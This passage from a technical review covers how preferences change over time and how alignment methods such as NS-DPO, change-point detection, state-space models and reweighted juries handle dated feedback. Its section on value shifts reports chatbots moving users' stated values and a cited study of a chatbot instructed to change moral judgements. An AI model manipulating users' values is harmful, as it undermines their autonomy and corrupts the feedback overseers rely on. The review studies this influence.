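Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, argue that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a system with a broad range of tasks. In their view, a general assistant should instead meet the standard of a good assistant, a specialised system should meet standards suited to its task, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. They would therefore not make the council's adviser follow any of the three opinion figures.

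A good adviser to a council would explain the evidence for tracking, its legal limits and how opinion has changed since the attack. It would not recommend tracking merely because 70 per cent of people wanted it that week. It would also gain nothing by making residents more afraid, because its success would no longer be measured by their satisfaction. The approach also suits an example from Carroll and colleagues in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A good assistant might remind her of the earlier request and ask whether she is sure, but it would not try to talk her out of her health concerns to make her easier to satisfy.

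The main objection is that events can change the standards people would accept, so the result depends on when they negotiate. If they negotiate in the week after the attack, they may agree that a good adviser should give the police what they ask for. The council could require broad agreement twice, a year apart, as some countries do for constitutional amendments. But this favours the existing standard and brings back some of the lock-in that comes with following initial preferences.

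Standards that people can agree on may also be too vague to settle a dispute. Calm and frightened people could both accept that an adviser should "respect privacy unless safety requires otherwise" but disagree about what safety requires. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular answer met the standard, and a developer who trained the system on those judgements would again need to know when people made them.

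Even so, a defined role for the AI system is a sensible starting point. It rules out some uses of people's preferences, such as rewarding a system for changing them, and leaves the developer with fewer cases in which the outcome depends on when people were asked.

### When a conversation changes the values it measures

A recent experiment suggests that ordinary conversations with language models can change which values people report as important, at least for a few minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States to four groups of 50. Three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the fourth read a fixed text that summarised what the same three models had written. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

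Each participant read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice for the person facing each. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wanted to stay. After each piece of advice, participants answered a different set of 19 questions from Schwartz's value questionnaire. They used AI only for the second dilemma, so the first set of answers gave a baseline and the third showed whether any change had lasted. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending a decision or arguing for any value. Each conversation ended once the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

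The researchers measured personal focus, which is the importance of openness to change and self-enhancement minus the importance of conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points on the six-point scale among participants who talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 among those who talked to Claude and 0.31 among those who talked to Gemini. In standard deviations, the increases were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. All three are more than twice the early rise in security during Poland's lockdown, though the two studies measured different things.

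Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, accounted for most of the change. People rated self-transcendence, which covers caring about others, almost as highly as before. It became less important relative to other values because they rated those values higher.

By the end of the next task, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The whole session took a median of 29 minutes, so the effect relative to that group lasted only minutes. But the gap closed partly because personal focus rose by 0.11 points in the group that had not used a chatbot, while it fell by 0.20 to 0.27 in the groups that had. The chatbot groups' value profiles had moved away from their starting point during the conversation, and more than half of that distance remained. Something else in the session, such as thinking about several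 dilemmas in a row, may have moved everyone in a similar direction.

The experiment doesn't establish what caused the shift. The chatbot groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second task, so extra time to think might explain part of it. Rahman and colleagues suggest the models may pass on an emphasis on individual achievement, which other researchers have found in the models' output, but they did not test this. They also did not score which action participants recommended, so we don't know whether the advice became more self-interested. The participants were all in the United States, and each dilemma set personal against social interests.

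Other effects can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks after five-minute chats, while neutral chats had no effect. In their own study, people's values moved even though the models had no such instructions. Participants' ratings of the chatbot on seven measures, including trust and likeability, together explained only 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far their values moved, which was not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't rely on user satisfaction to detect this kind of influence.

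A shift of this size could hide the effect of a war or an attack. Suppose an attack lowers personal focus by 0.15 points because people care more about security and conformity. If the developer used a plain questionnaire before the attack and a chatbot interview afterwards, and the chatbot raised personal focus by 0.38, the data would show a rise of 0.23. Using the chatbot both times would cancel the error only if it affected calm and frightened people equally and the company had not updated it in between.

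Training on such answers could also make the shift grow. Suppose people give personal goals a weight of 1 when they are away from the system, and talking to it adds half of the system's own weight for those goals. If the system's weight starts at 1, people will answer 1.5. Once the developer retrains the system to match, people will answer 1.75, then 1.875 after the next retraining, approaching 2. To the developer, it would look as if preferences were drifting and the model was tracking them, although people's priorities away from the system had not changed. The one-half figure is invented, and nobody has shown that this loop occurs with values.

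Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before a conversation, measuring them without the model, or asking again after a delay. A developer could have a random subset of a panel always answer a plain questionnaire before using the system. That would remove the immediate effect of the conversation but not the effects of months of earlier use. To estimate those, the developer would also need people who rarely use AI systems, who may become hard to find and may differ from everyone else in other ways.

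## Fitting a model to dated comparisons

Whichever preferences a developer follows, the model needs a rule for combining answers from different dates. The developer can keep only recent answers, give older answers less weight, split the data where preferences change suddenly, or model how preference scores change over time. For language models, the main method is non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which gives older answers less weight. In simulations it was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but its developers did not test it on a real event. Like any method that only reduces the weight of old answers, it reacts slowly to a sudden change and treats a temporary reaction as if it would last.

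### Scores that depend on the date

A time-dependent Bradley-Terry model lets each option's score vary with time t:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA(t) − rB(t)))).

*Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) credits the first such models to the statisticians Glickman and, in separate work, Fahrmeir and Tutz. Much of the early work was about sport, where a team's strength varies from match to match. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) applies the same idea to users' preferences in recommender systems.

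The simplest method, fitting the model to each month separately, can leave too little data for each fit. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, so 100 answers a month would leave most pairs without any data, and an option that won all its comparisons would get an infinite score. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) reduces this problem by averaging comparisons across nearby dates, then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model at each date.

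Averaging works well if preferences change gradually, but it blurs a sudden change. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the private phone system in months seven and eight, then 35 per cent in month nine, when an epidemic starts. Averaging months seven to nine gives 58 per cent for month eight, so the fall seems to begin before the epidemic.

### Windows and discounting

Suppose the developer has ten months of data on the phone systems, with 100 answers a month, and the epidemic starts at the beginning of month nine. If the change lasts, the model should predict that 35 per cent will choose privacy in month eleven. Pooling all the answers gives 63 per cent.

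A sliding window keeps only the answers from the last few months. Exponential discounting keeps every answer but gives those from month t a weight of γ^(10−t), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, answers from month ten have a weight of 1, those from month nine 0.8, and those from month one 0.13. The two epidemic months then have a total weight of 1.8 and the eight earlier months 2.66, so the model predicts

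(1.8 × 35 + 2.66 × 70) / 4.46 = 56 per cent.

With γ = 0.6 it predicts 47 per cent. To get the majority right, γ has to be below about 0.66.

Giving answers unequal weights makes the estimate noisier. The equivalent number of equally weighted answers is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For γ = 0.6 this is 100 × 2.485² / 1.562, so the 1,000 weighted answers are equivalent to about 395 equally weighted ones.

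| Method | Predicted share choosing privacy | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 63% | 1,000 |
| Window of five months | 56% | 500 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.8 | 56% | 725 |
| Window of three months | 47% | 300 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.6 | 47% | 395 |
| Only answers since the epidemic began | 35% | 200 |

In this example, discounting makes better use of the data than a window that gives the same prediction. A window's forecast also changes in steps. A three-month window predicts 58 per cent after month nine, 47 after month ten and 35 after month eleven, so its forecast keeps falling for two months after opinion has settled. Windows suit a developer who has reason to think preferences have been stable for a known period, or who has to delete old data anyway.

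Discounting suits gradual drift, because no single date makes the old answers useless, but the estimates still lag behind the change. With a long record, the weighted average age of the answers is γ / (1 − γ) months, which is four months for γ = 0.8 and one and a half for γ = 0.6. If the score difference moves by 0.1 a month, the estimate for the latest month will be off by 0.4 or 0.15 respectively.

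The best γ depends on the size of the shift, which a developer doesn't know when choosing γ. For the fall from 70 to 35 per cent, a γ of about 0.2 gives the smallest typical error, 4.1 percentage points, counting both outdated answers and noise. Using only the 200 answers given since the epidemic began reduces the error to 3.4 points. But if the share had fallen only to 65 per cent, the best γ would be about 0.6, with an error of 3.0 points, and discarding the old answers would give a slightly larger error.

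### Detecting a change point

If preferences jump and then settle, the developer can estimate the date of the jump and fit separate models before and after it. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, assume that scores stay constant between jumps. Their method finds the way of dividing the record into segments that minimises

misfit of the separate Bradley-Terry models + penalty × number of segments.

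The misfit is the sum of −log(p) over all answers, where p is the probability the model gave the answer a person chose. Without the penalty, the method would split the data far too often, because extra segments never make the fit worse.

In the phone example, one model for all ten months has a misfit of 659.0, and two models divided at month nine have a misfit of 618.2. The split reduces the misfit by 40.8, so the method makes it if the penalty is below that. A common rule of thumb would put the penalty at about 7 for 1,000 answers. With that penalty, the method would already make the split after one month of the epidemic, when the reduction is 22.8. If the share had fallen only to 65 per cent, the reduction after two months would be 0.9, and the method would treat all ten months as one segment.

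Li and colleagues prove that their method finds the right number of jumps, with high probability, if there are enough comparisons between jumps. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the jump's size, so a jump half as large needs four times as many comparisons. If every pair of options can come up, the number needed also grows with the square of the number of options. The requirement is much stricter when some options almost always win. A developer with hundreds of options may have to look for a jump in a few important comparisons first.

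After an attack or an invasion, the developer usually knows the date and can enter the change point by hand. But people may react before the official date, as when Russian troops were massing at Ukraine's border, or months later, when they lose income. The method also assumes that preferences stay constant between change points, so it would represent gradual drift as a series of sudden changes that never happened.

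### Separating lasting and temporary shifts

A state-space model treats the scores as hidden quantities that move according to a stated rule, and the answers as noisy signs of where they are. Let D(t) be the score of privacy minus the score of tracing in month t. A model with a lasting part m and a temporary part e is

D(t) = m(t) + e(t)

m(t) = m(t−1) + a small random step, or a larger one in the month of an event

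e(t) = φ × e(t−1) + a shock in the month of an event.

Each month, the temporary part shrinks to a fraction φ = exp(−1/λ) of its previous size, where λ is the fading time, in months, from the first section's equation.

A common way to fit such a model is the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It first carries the old estimate forward and makes it less certain, because the score may have changed. It then moves the estimate towards the new answers, and moves it further if the old estimate was less certain. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) relates this filter to Glicko, a rating system based on paired contests. If the random steps have size zero, the model becomes the static Bradley-Terry model.

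Exponential discounting is close to a special case of this model. Suppose there are no events and the random steps have a standard deviation of 0.05, which moves the share by about one percentage point a month. With 100 answers a month, the filter eventually closes about 20 per cent of the gap between its old estimate and the new answers each month, as discounting with γ = 0.8 does. A developer who chooses γ = 0.8 is therefore in effect assuming that preferences move by about one point a month, whereas the epidemic moved them by 35 points.

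The state-space model closes 96 per cent of the gap and estimates privacy's share at 36 per cent if the shock's standard deviation is set to 1 for month nine only. Discounting with γ = 0.8 still gives 62 per cent at that point.

The two methods also differ once the developer stops collecting answers. Discounting then multiplies every weight by the same factor each month, so the fitted scores don't change or show that the data are getting old. The state-space model's estimates become less certain each month.

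The two parts matter most when a shift fades. Suppose the epidemic's effect on the score difference halves every month after month nine. The table ignores sampling noise and compares the true share choosing privacy with forecasts made from all earlier months.

| Month | True share | Forecast from pooling | Forecast with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 53% | 66% | 56% |
| 11 | 62% | 65% | 55% |
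| 12 | 66% | 65% | 58% |
| 13 | 68% | 65% | 61% |

Discounting helps in month ten, but from month eleven the pooled forecast is closer to the true share, because the discounted model has fitted the emergency preference just as people are abandoning it. A lower γ would follow the true share more closely, but with more noise, and it would still be a month behind.

A state-space model with the right φ would forecast the recovery, but φ is hard to learn in time. After month nine, the developer can't tell a lasting shift from a temporary one. If the whole shift lasts, the share in month ten will be 35 per cent, and if half of it fades, 53 per cent. A sample of 100 answers is usually enough to tell these two cases apart, but not to tell apart the many possible mixtures of a lasting part and a temporary part that fades at an unknown speed. Using an estimate of φ from an earlier event would help.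 If the early rise in security in Poland was wholly temporary, its φ was between about 0.1 and 0.2 a month, though that estimate came from only 215 people.

Neither part of the model handles circumstances that recur, so the developer needs a context term, such as E in the earlier epidemic model. With γ = 0.8, answers from an epidemic two years ago have less than 1 per cent of the weight of last month's, although they may be the best guide to the next epidemic. Gao, Huang and colleagues criticise existing personalisation methods in *Beyond Static Profiles* for treating preferences as fixed or as changing only with time. Their dataset of 10,000 entries separates stable preferences from situational ones, which depend on context.

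### How NS-DPO weights old answers

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies discounting to the training of language models. The method changes one factor in the DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces.

DPO starts from a goal: find the model π that earns the highest expected score r while staying close to the original model π₀. The best model for prompt x gives response a the probability

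π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) × exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model near the original, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, a) = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of the chosen response a and the rejected response a′. The term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

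h = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(a′ | x) / π₀(a′ | x)).

The model therefore gives the observed choice a probability of σ(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h)). The ordinary DPO loss is the average of −log σ(h) over all n answers.

Son and colleagues let the scores depend on time, as in the time-dependent Bradley-Terry model. They want a language model for the current period T, but the answers come from earlier periods. They therefore multiply each answer's term by a weight that shrinks with its age:

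NS-DPO loss = −(1/n) × sum over answers i of γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × log σ(hᵢ).

An answer from the latest period, T − 1, has a weight of 1. When γ = 1, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss. The weights are based on a judgement that recent answers are a better guide to the present, and are not derived from the Bradley-Terry model. The developer has to decide separately whether recent preferences deserve priority.

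In the ten-month example, γ = 0.6 reduces the average weight to about 0.25. Each training step then moves the model roughly a quarter as far as before, unless the developer raises the learning rate. Son and colleagues likewise found that training took more steps when γ was lower.

### Why the error shrinks slowly

Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best model for the current period. The proof covers a simplified language model whose scores are weighted sums of d known features of the prompt and response. It also assumes that

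- people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with weights that may change in each period
- the total movement of those weights stays below a known limit, B
- every period supplies a similar number of answers, so n grows in proportion to T
- the original model's responses are varied enough to cover those of the best model.

The second assumption counts movement in both directions. In the phone example, the epidemic moves the score difference by 1.47, so a shift that later fades completely uses up 2.93 of the limit.

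If preferences never change, all n answers are equally useful, and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Four times as many answers halve it. With changing preferences, the developer has to forget some of the data. The proof sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)).

The effective number of periods is proportional to 1 / (1 − γ), and therefore to the square root of T. Because n grows with T, the effective number of answers grows only as n^(1/2). The error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so it shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving the error now takes 16 times as many answers.

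This guarantee can't hold for every pattern of change that the second assumption allows, because that assumption limits the total amount of change but not its timing. Suppose preferences stay the same for 99 periods and jump just after the last answers arrive. No method can learn about the jump from these data, however many answers there are, so the error cannot shrink towards zero. The result is therefore more believable for changes that happened some time ago than for the first weeks of a war, when a developer would most want a guarantee.

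### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data that met the assumptions of the proof. Preferences stayed constant for the first 33 of 100 time steps, moved gradually for the next 33, and then stayed at their new position. NS-DPO predicted more than 80 per cent of new comparisons correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the value of about 0.94 that the theoretical formula would give. A sliding window eventually did about as well, but it took longer to train, and its accuracy depended more on the window's length than NS-DPO's did on γ.

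They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on three sets of comparisons with simulated dates. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the trained model and the current preferences favour the same response.

| Comparisons | Simulated change over 100 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from opinion in the United States to opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, methods that ignore time about 55% |
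| General prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset | Sudden, from one reward model's choices to another's at step 51, 66 or 81 | About equal when up to 70% of choices changed, NS-DPO ahead when more did |
| Prompts from a dataset on harmlessness | Sudden or gradual, from the more helpful response to the safer one | NS-DPO ahead, by more than 10 points under gradual change |

NS-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO reached 20 points when preferences changed suddenly late in the record. If the change comes at step 81, only 20 per cent of the data show the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95, the value Son and colleagues used for the first two datasets, gives the new data 65 per cent of the weight. In tests where preferences did not change, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

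For the third dataset, they calculated γ from the date of the change, which they knew because they had chosen it:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − change point).

For a change at step 81, this gives 0.76 and leaves the old answers with less than 1 per cent of the weight. The method therefore discarded the old data at the right moment, which a developer facing a real shift could do only after detecting it. The paper's printed formula for the gradual version has the weights of the two reward models the wrong way round. The weight on helpfulness should fall from 1 to 0 between steps 33 and 66 while the weight on safety rises.

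The simulated changes were much larger than most of those in real surveys. On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO had no clear advantage until more than 70 per cent of choices reversed. By comparison, the share of Ukrainians who would vote to join the European Union had risen by 15 percentage points after two years of war. Accuracy can also miss changes of this size. If a test records only the majority's choice, a model that still predicts 70 per cent support for an option loses no accuracy when support falls to 55 per cent, because the majority still chooses that option.

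Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this made no meaningful difference. This is possibly because the test step never appeared in the training data, so good predictions depended on the model treating step 101 as more like step 100 than step 1. A date alone also doesn't describe what is happening, so the result doesn't rule out that adding a description of the circumstances, such as the number of infections, would help.

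### Methods that forget selectively or ignore dates

Discounting gives less weight to all old answers, including those on subjects an event has not affected, such as recipes. With γ = 0.6, the typical error for a recipe question with 1,000 answers, split 70 to 30, rises from about 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, with no benefit.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to discard only outdated information. It chooses one of several language models' responses for a user and receives only the user's rating of that response. It predicts ratings from features learned by a small neural network and tracks how uncertain its predictions are for each combination of features. Normally, every new rating reduces this uncertainty. If a prediction is further off than usual for that user, PEARL raises the uncertainty for the combination of features involved and leaves the rest unchanged.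 It then tries more varied responses where the uncertainty is high.

They tested PEARL on the PRISM data, with 1,500 users, 21 language models and simulated changes in preferences. It scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods with sliding windows or discounting. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the predicted best.

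A large error can come from ordinary noise as well as from a changed preference. PEARL reduced its certainty after about 40 per cent of interactions, so noise must often trigger the reduction. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that its error tracker responds to a shift within one interaction, but a single careless rating would move the tracker in the same way. Reacting to noise may be harmless when the system can quickly try another response, but it would be riskier in a reward model that a developer uses to retrain a language model for millions of people.

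*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) introduces DZ-TiDPO, a method that adds time decay to preference optimisation. It applies to changes over the turns of a conversation, such as a user revising an earlier request, rather than to shifts over months. The paper describes the method as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to build time decay into preference optimisation, but NS-DPO had already done this for dated datasets.

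Many public datasets of human feedback have no dates, so none of these weights can be calculated for them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative. Distributionally robust methods train a model to do well under the worst case among all datasets that differ from the real one by less than a set amount. This can protect against a moderate shift in any direction. But the protection also covers shifts that never happen, and the model does not move towards the new preferences when a shift does happen.

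### Checking a fit on later answers

A random test set contains the same mixture of old and new answers as the training data, so an outdated model can score well on it, just as a model that lacks context can. The test should instead match how the developer will use the model, by fitting it to months one to five and predicting month six, then fitting it to months one to six and predicting month seven, and so on. The developer must make every choice, including γ, the window length and the date of a change point, using only answers from before the test month. Estimates that use later answers are fine for describing the past, but they make forecasts look more accurate than they were.

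The average −log(p) per answer is a better score for this test than accuracy, because it also penalises wrong predictions of how many people will choose each option. In month ten of the example with a lasting shift, the pooled model scores 0.85, discounting with γ = 0.6 scores 0.74, and discounting with γ = 0.2 scores 0.66. The lowest possible expected score is 0.65.

In a quiet month, γ = 0.2 is only about 0.003 per answer worse than pooling, because its estimates are noisier. Its advantage of 0.19 in month ten therefore outweighs its losses over dozens of quiet months. Which γ performs best on the test depends almost entirely on whether the test period contains an event. A developer who tuned γ during two calm years would choose a value close to 1, and the model would predict poorly in the next epidemic.

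It is therefore better to report scores for quiet months separately from scores for the months after an event. If the record contains no event, the developer can add simulated shifts of realistic size, some lasting and some fading. The test should also extend more than one month ahead. In the example with a fading shift, γ = 0.6 does better than pooling one month after the epidemic begins but worse in each of the next three months, so a developer who stopped checking after month ten would choose the wrong method.

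When the same people answer in every wave, a model with a separate score for each person can do well simply by reusing the scores of people whose preferences never change. Holding out some people as well as some months shows whether the model can predict how the event affects people it was not fitted to. The small fresh sample in each wave can supply these held-out people.

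## Updating from a small new sample, or from a language model's estimate

After a war or an epidemic, a developer may not have the time or money to collect a full set of comparisons again. The developer could instead keep most of the old preference model and re-estimate a few numbers from a small new sample. This can work if the event has changed how much people care about things the model already covers. The developer could also ask a language model how opinion has changed. In tests, language models described a country's attitudes fairly well but often missed changes in them, so their estimates can't replace a sample of people.

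### Keeping the scoring functions and changing the weights

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, starts from a large set of comparisons by many people. From these the developer learns a few scoring functions, v₁ to v_K, which everyone shares. Each person also has a weight for each function, and the person's score for option x is

w₁ × v₁(x) + w₂ × v₂(x) + … + w_K × v_K(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula still turns differences between these scores into probabilities. When values may have shifted, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions and estimates only their weights, which are six numbers per person if there are six functions. Freedman cites a study in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's weights.

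Suppose there are two functions, one for privacy and one for public health. In the quiet year, people give privacy a weight of 1 and public health a weight of 0.5. In a new sample taken during the epidemic, the weight on privacy is still 1, but the weight on public health is 1.5.

| Option | Privacy | Public health | Score in the quiet year | Score in the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private phone system | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
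| Contact tracing | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Keep hospital records sealed | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share records with researchers | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The new weights reverse the choice between the phone systems, as in the first section's example. They also lower the predicted share of people who would keep hospital records sealed from 65 to 45 per cent, even if nobody in the new sample answered that question.

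This saves a lot of questions, but the second prediction may be wrong. In Gerdon and colleagues' German survey, the outbreak barely changed acceptance of several other uses of health data. If people reacted the same way here, most would still want the hospital records sealed.

In Freedman's method, the developer picks a jury of these personal models instead of averaging people's weights. The AI system writes several candidate answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one to give. The developer can therefore see how each juror's model voted, which a single reward model trained on everyone's answers would not show.

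### A test on simulated people from three centuries

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The scoring functions were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman fixed these in advance rather than learning them from data, and chose each century's typical weights by hand. For example, most of the simulated 16th-century people gave high weights to authority and purity and a negative weight to equality.

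The calibration set had six questions, on subjects such as blasphemy, divorce and redistribution, with eight possible answers each. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two separate instances of it rated each answer on the six concerns from −2 to 2. Each simulated person then compared 20 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question, and made the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model implies.

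The weights estimated from those 20 comparisons ranked two answers to a new question in the same order as the true weights 91 per cent of the time for the 16th century, 86 per cent for the 20th and 90 per cent for the 21st. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Juries of 30 then voted on women's rights, marriage and the punishment of witches, under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the answer that won most often was the same under all four rules in seven of nine cases.

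The choice of voting rule mattered more for juries with ten members from each century. On women's rights, two rules that rely on first choices usually selected an answer denying women the vote, while two that use full rankings usually selected one granting it to women who had worked in a war. The 16th-century jurors were only a third of the jury, but they largely agreed on a first choice, and the others were divided. If a developer keeps early respondents on the jury, a united minority from before an event could likewise outvote a divided majority from after it.

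The simulation shows that 20 comparisons can recover six weights if people choose according to those weights, but it cannot show that real people choose this way or that six concerns describe how morality has changed. Freedman notes that the weights set by hand largely determine which winners single-century juries choose.

None of the six functions covers whether a person believes in witches, and one result suggests that this omission matters. Under every voting rule, the 20th-century jury most often chose an answer saying that judges have a duty to punish witches. With the average weights of the "traditionalist" half of that group, this answer scores 4.8, while an answer defending the accused as innocent old women scores −0.1. But someone can care a great deal about authority and purity and still not want to punish witches, because she doesn't believe they exist.

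### Concerns that no scoring function covers

The same problem can arise after a war. Suppose people choose between two contact-tracing apps that are equally private and effective, but a company in the invading country makes one of them. A model with functions only for privacy and public health gives both apps the same score, whatever its weights. It predicts a 50-50 split even if 90 per cent of people choose the domestic app, and collecting more answers will not correct the prediction.

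A small difference between the apps can make the model's predictions worse. If the domestic app scores 0.2 higher on privacy, the model can reproduce the 90 per cent by raising the weight on privacy to 11, because a score difference of 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 gives 90 per cent. It would then predict that almost everyone prefers the private phone system to contact tracing. Other answers in the sample would hold the weight down, as would the penalty on large weights that Freedman uses, but the model would still put too much weight on privacy.

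Scoring functions learned from data can still miss a concern that an event creates. If nobody cared before the war where an app came from, the first dataset won't reflect that concern. Asking the same questions after the war may also miss it, because none of them mentions the app's origin. A developer should therefore add some questions about the event and leave them out when estimating the weights. If the reweighted model predicts these answers much worse than noise would explain, it probably needs a new scoring function and more data.

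Freedman also derives a limit on how far a jury can be from the current population. It assumes that the developer recruits new jurors in every round and keeps those from the last ω rounds. The distance is at most

error in the estimated weights + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2,

where δ is the most that the population's values can move between rounds. If they move by up to 0.1 a quarter and the jury covers four quarters, the last term is 0.15. This is small for gradual drift, but right after a sudden shift three-quarters of the jurors would still have the old values. The formula also measures values only through the fixed scoring functions, so it does not count a concern that they leave out.

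### When an assistant holds people back

Freedman's method measures values after they have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) instead models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that may slow the change itself.

In their equations, V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that best suit current conditions. E can drift gradually or jump. At each step the record moves towards the user's values by λ(V − M). The user's values move by

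α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration.

The first term is the influence of the assistant, which follows the user's earlier values. The second is what the user learns from the new conditions.

Suppose V and M start at 0, an event moves E to 1, w = 0.1, and there is no social influence or random exploration. Without an assistant, the user covers 65 per cent of the distance to E in ten steps. With an assistant, α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the user covers only 33 per cent. A developer who surveyed users then would get accurate answers, but the answers would understate how far users would have moved without the assistant.

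Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of a fixed strength can lock people into outdated values, and they favour alignment that adapts. In their equations, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, so people may keep relying on it even when both the record and the values are out of date.

The model illustrates a possible mechanism but does not estimate its size. It assumes that each situation has a best set of values, which people would dispute after a terrorist attack. Compared with Freedman's proposal, it gives a developer a reason to update often but no procedure for finding out what people now prefer.

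### Asking a language model how opinion has moved

Asking a language model for an estimate costs almost nothing and takes seconds. In each of the three tests below, researchers asked a model what percentage of people would choose each answer to a survey question, then compared its answers with real surveys.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared language models with public opinion at different times, using 75 questions that appear in each of the last three waves of the World Values Survey. For each model, it looked only at countries whose opinions the model already matched well, and it reported results for models with at least five such countries. These models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the most recent wave most closely.

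The prompts named no year, so the test shows which period the models resemble by default, not whether they can follow a change. The models' errors were also large compared with most real changes. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as someone from Germany, its answers differed from the German ones by an average of 0.087, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the largest possible difference. For a yes-or-no question, that is an error of almost 9 percentage points. Asking in German and supplying five real German results reduced the average difference only to 0.078.

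Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, directly tested movement in countries' values. They took World Values Survey results for 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023, and used ten indicators to place each country on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on self-expression. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

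| Language model | Distance from a country's latest position | Years behind the latest survey | Share of movement captured in ten steadily changing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% |

The first two columns of figures come from prompts that named the country but no year, and the last column comes from prompts that named both. On average across countries, the latest survey was the best match for every language model, as Liu and colleagues found. But it was the best match for only 36 to 57 per cent of countries, depending on the model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

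The models moved most countries in roughly the right direction, but this was easy because nearly all the countries had become more secular and more focused on self-expression. Daryani and her co-authors therefore tested whether the models also got the timing of each country's changes right. They shuffled the order of a model's steps and checked whether the match with the real steps got worse. The match got significantly worse for Gemini and, by a narrow margin, for Claude, but not for the other two models. Only Gemini passed every version of the test.

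Six countries, including Japan and India, had clearly reversed direction. Four language models estimated the trend in each country, and their estimates reversed sharply at the right time in seven of the 24 cases. In only four of those seven, the estimated change was also at least half as large as the real one. This is the most worrying result for a developer, because opinion that shifts after an attack and then recovers is also a reversal.

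Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, examined single questions instead of a map. They collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair covered the same question in the same country in two different years. They asked six language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, to estimate both results. To avoid mistaking errors about a country for errors about change, they kept only the 75 per cent of cases in which a model's undated answer was closest to at least one real survey.

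The table shows how often both estimates were within 0.10 of the real results, or 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no question. The last column uses the model's undated answer for both years. The ranges cover the six models.

| Size of the real change | Both estimates close, with years named | Both close, using one undated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 48–68% |
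| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 0% |

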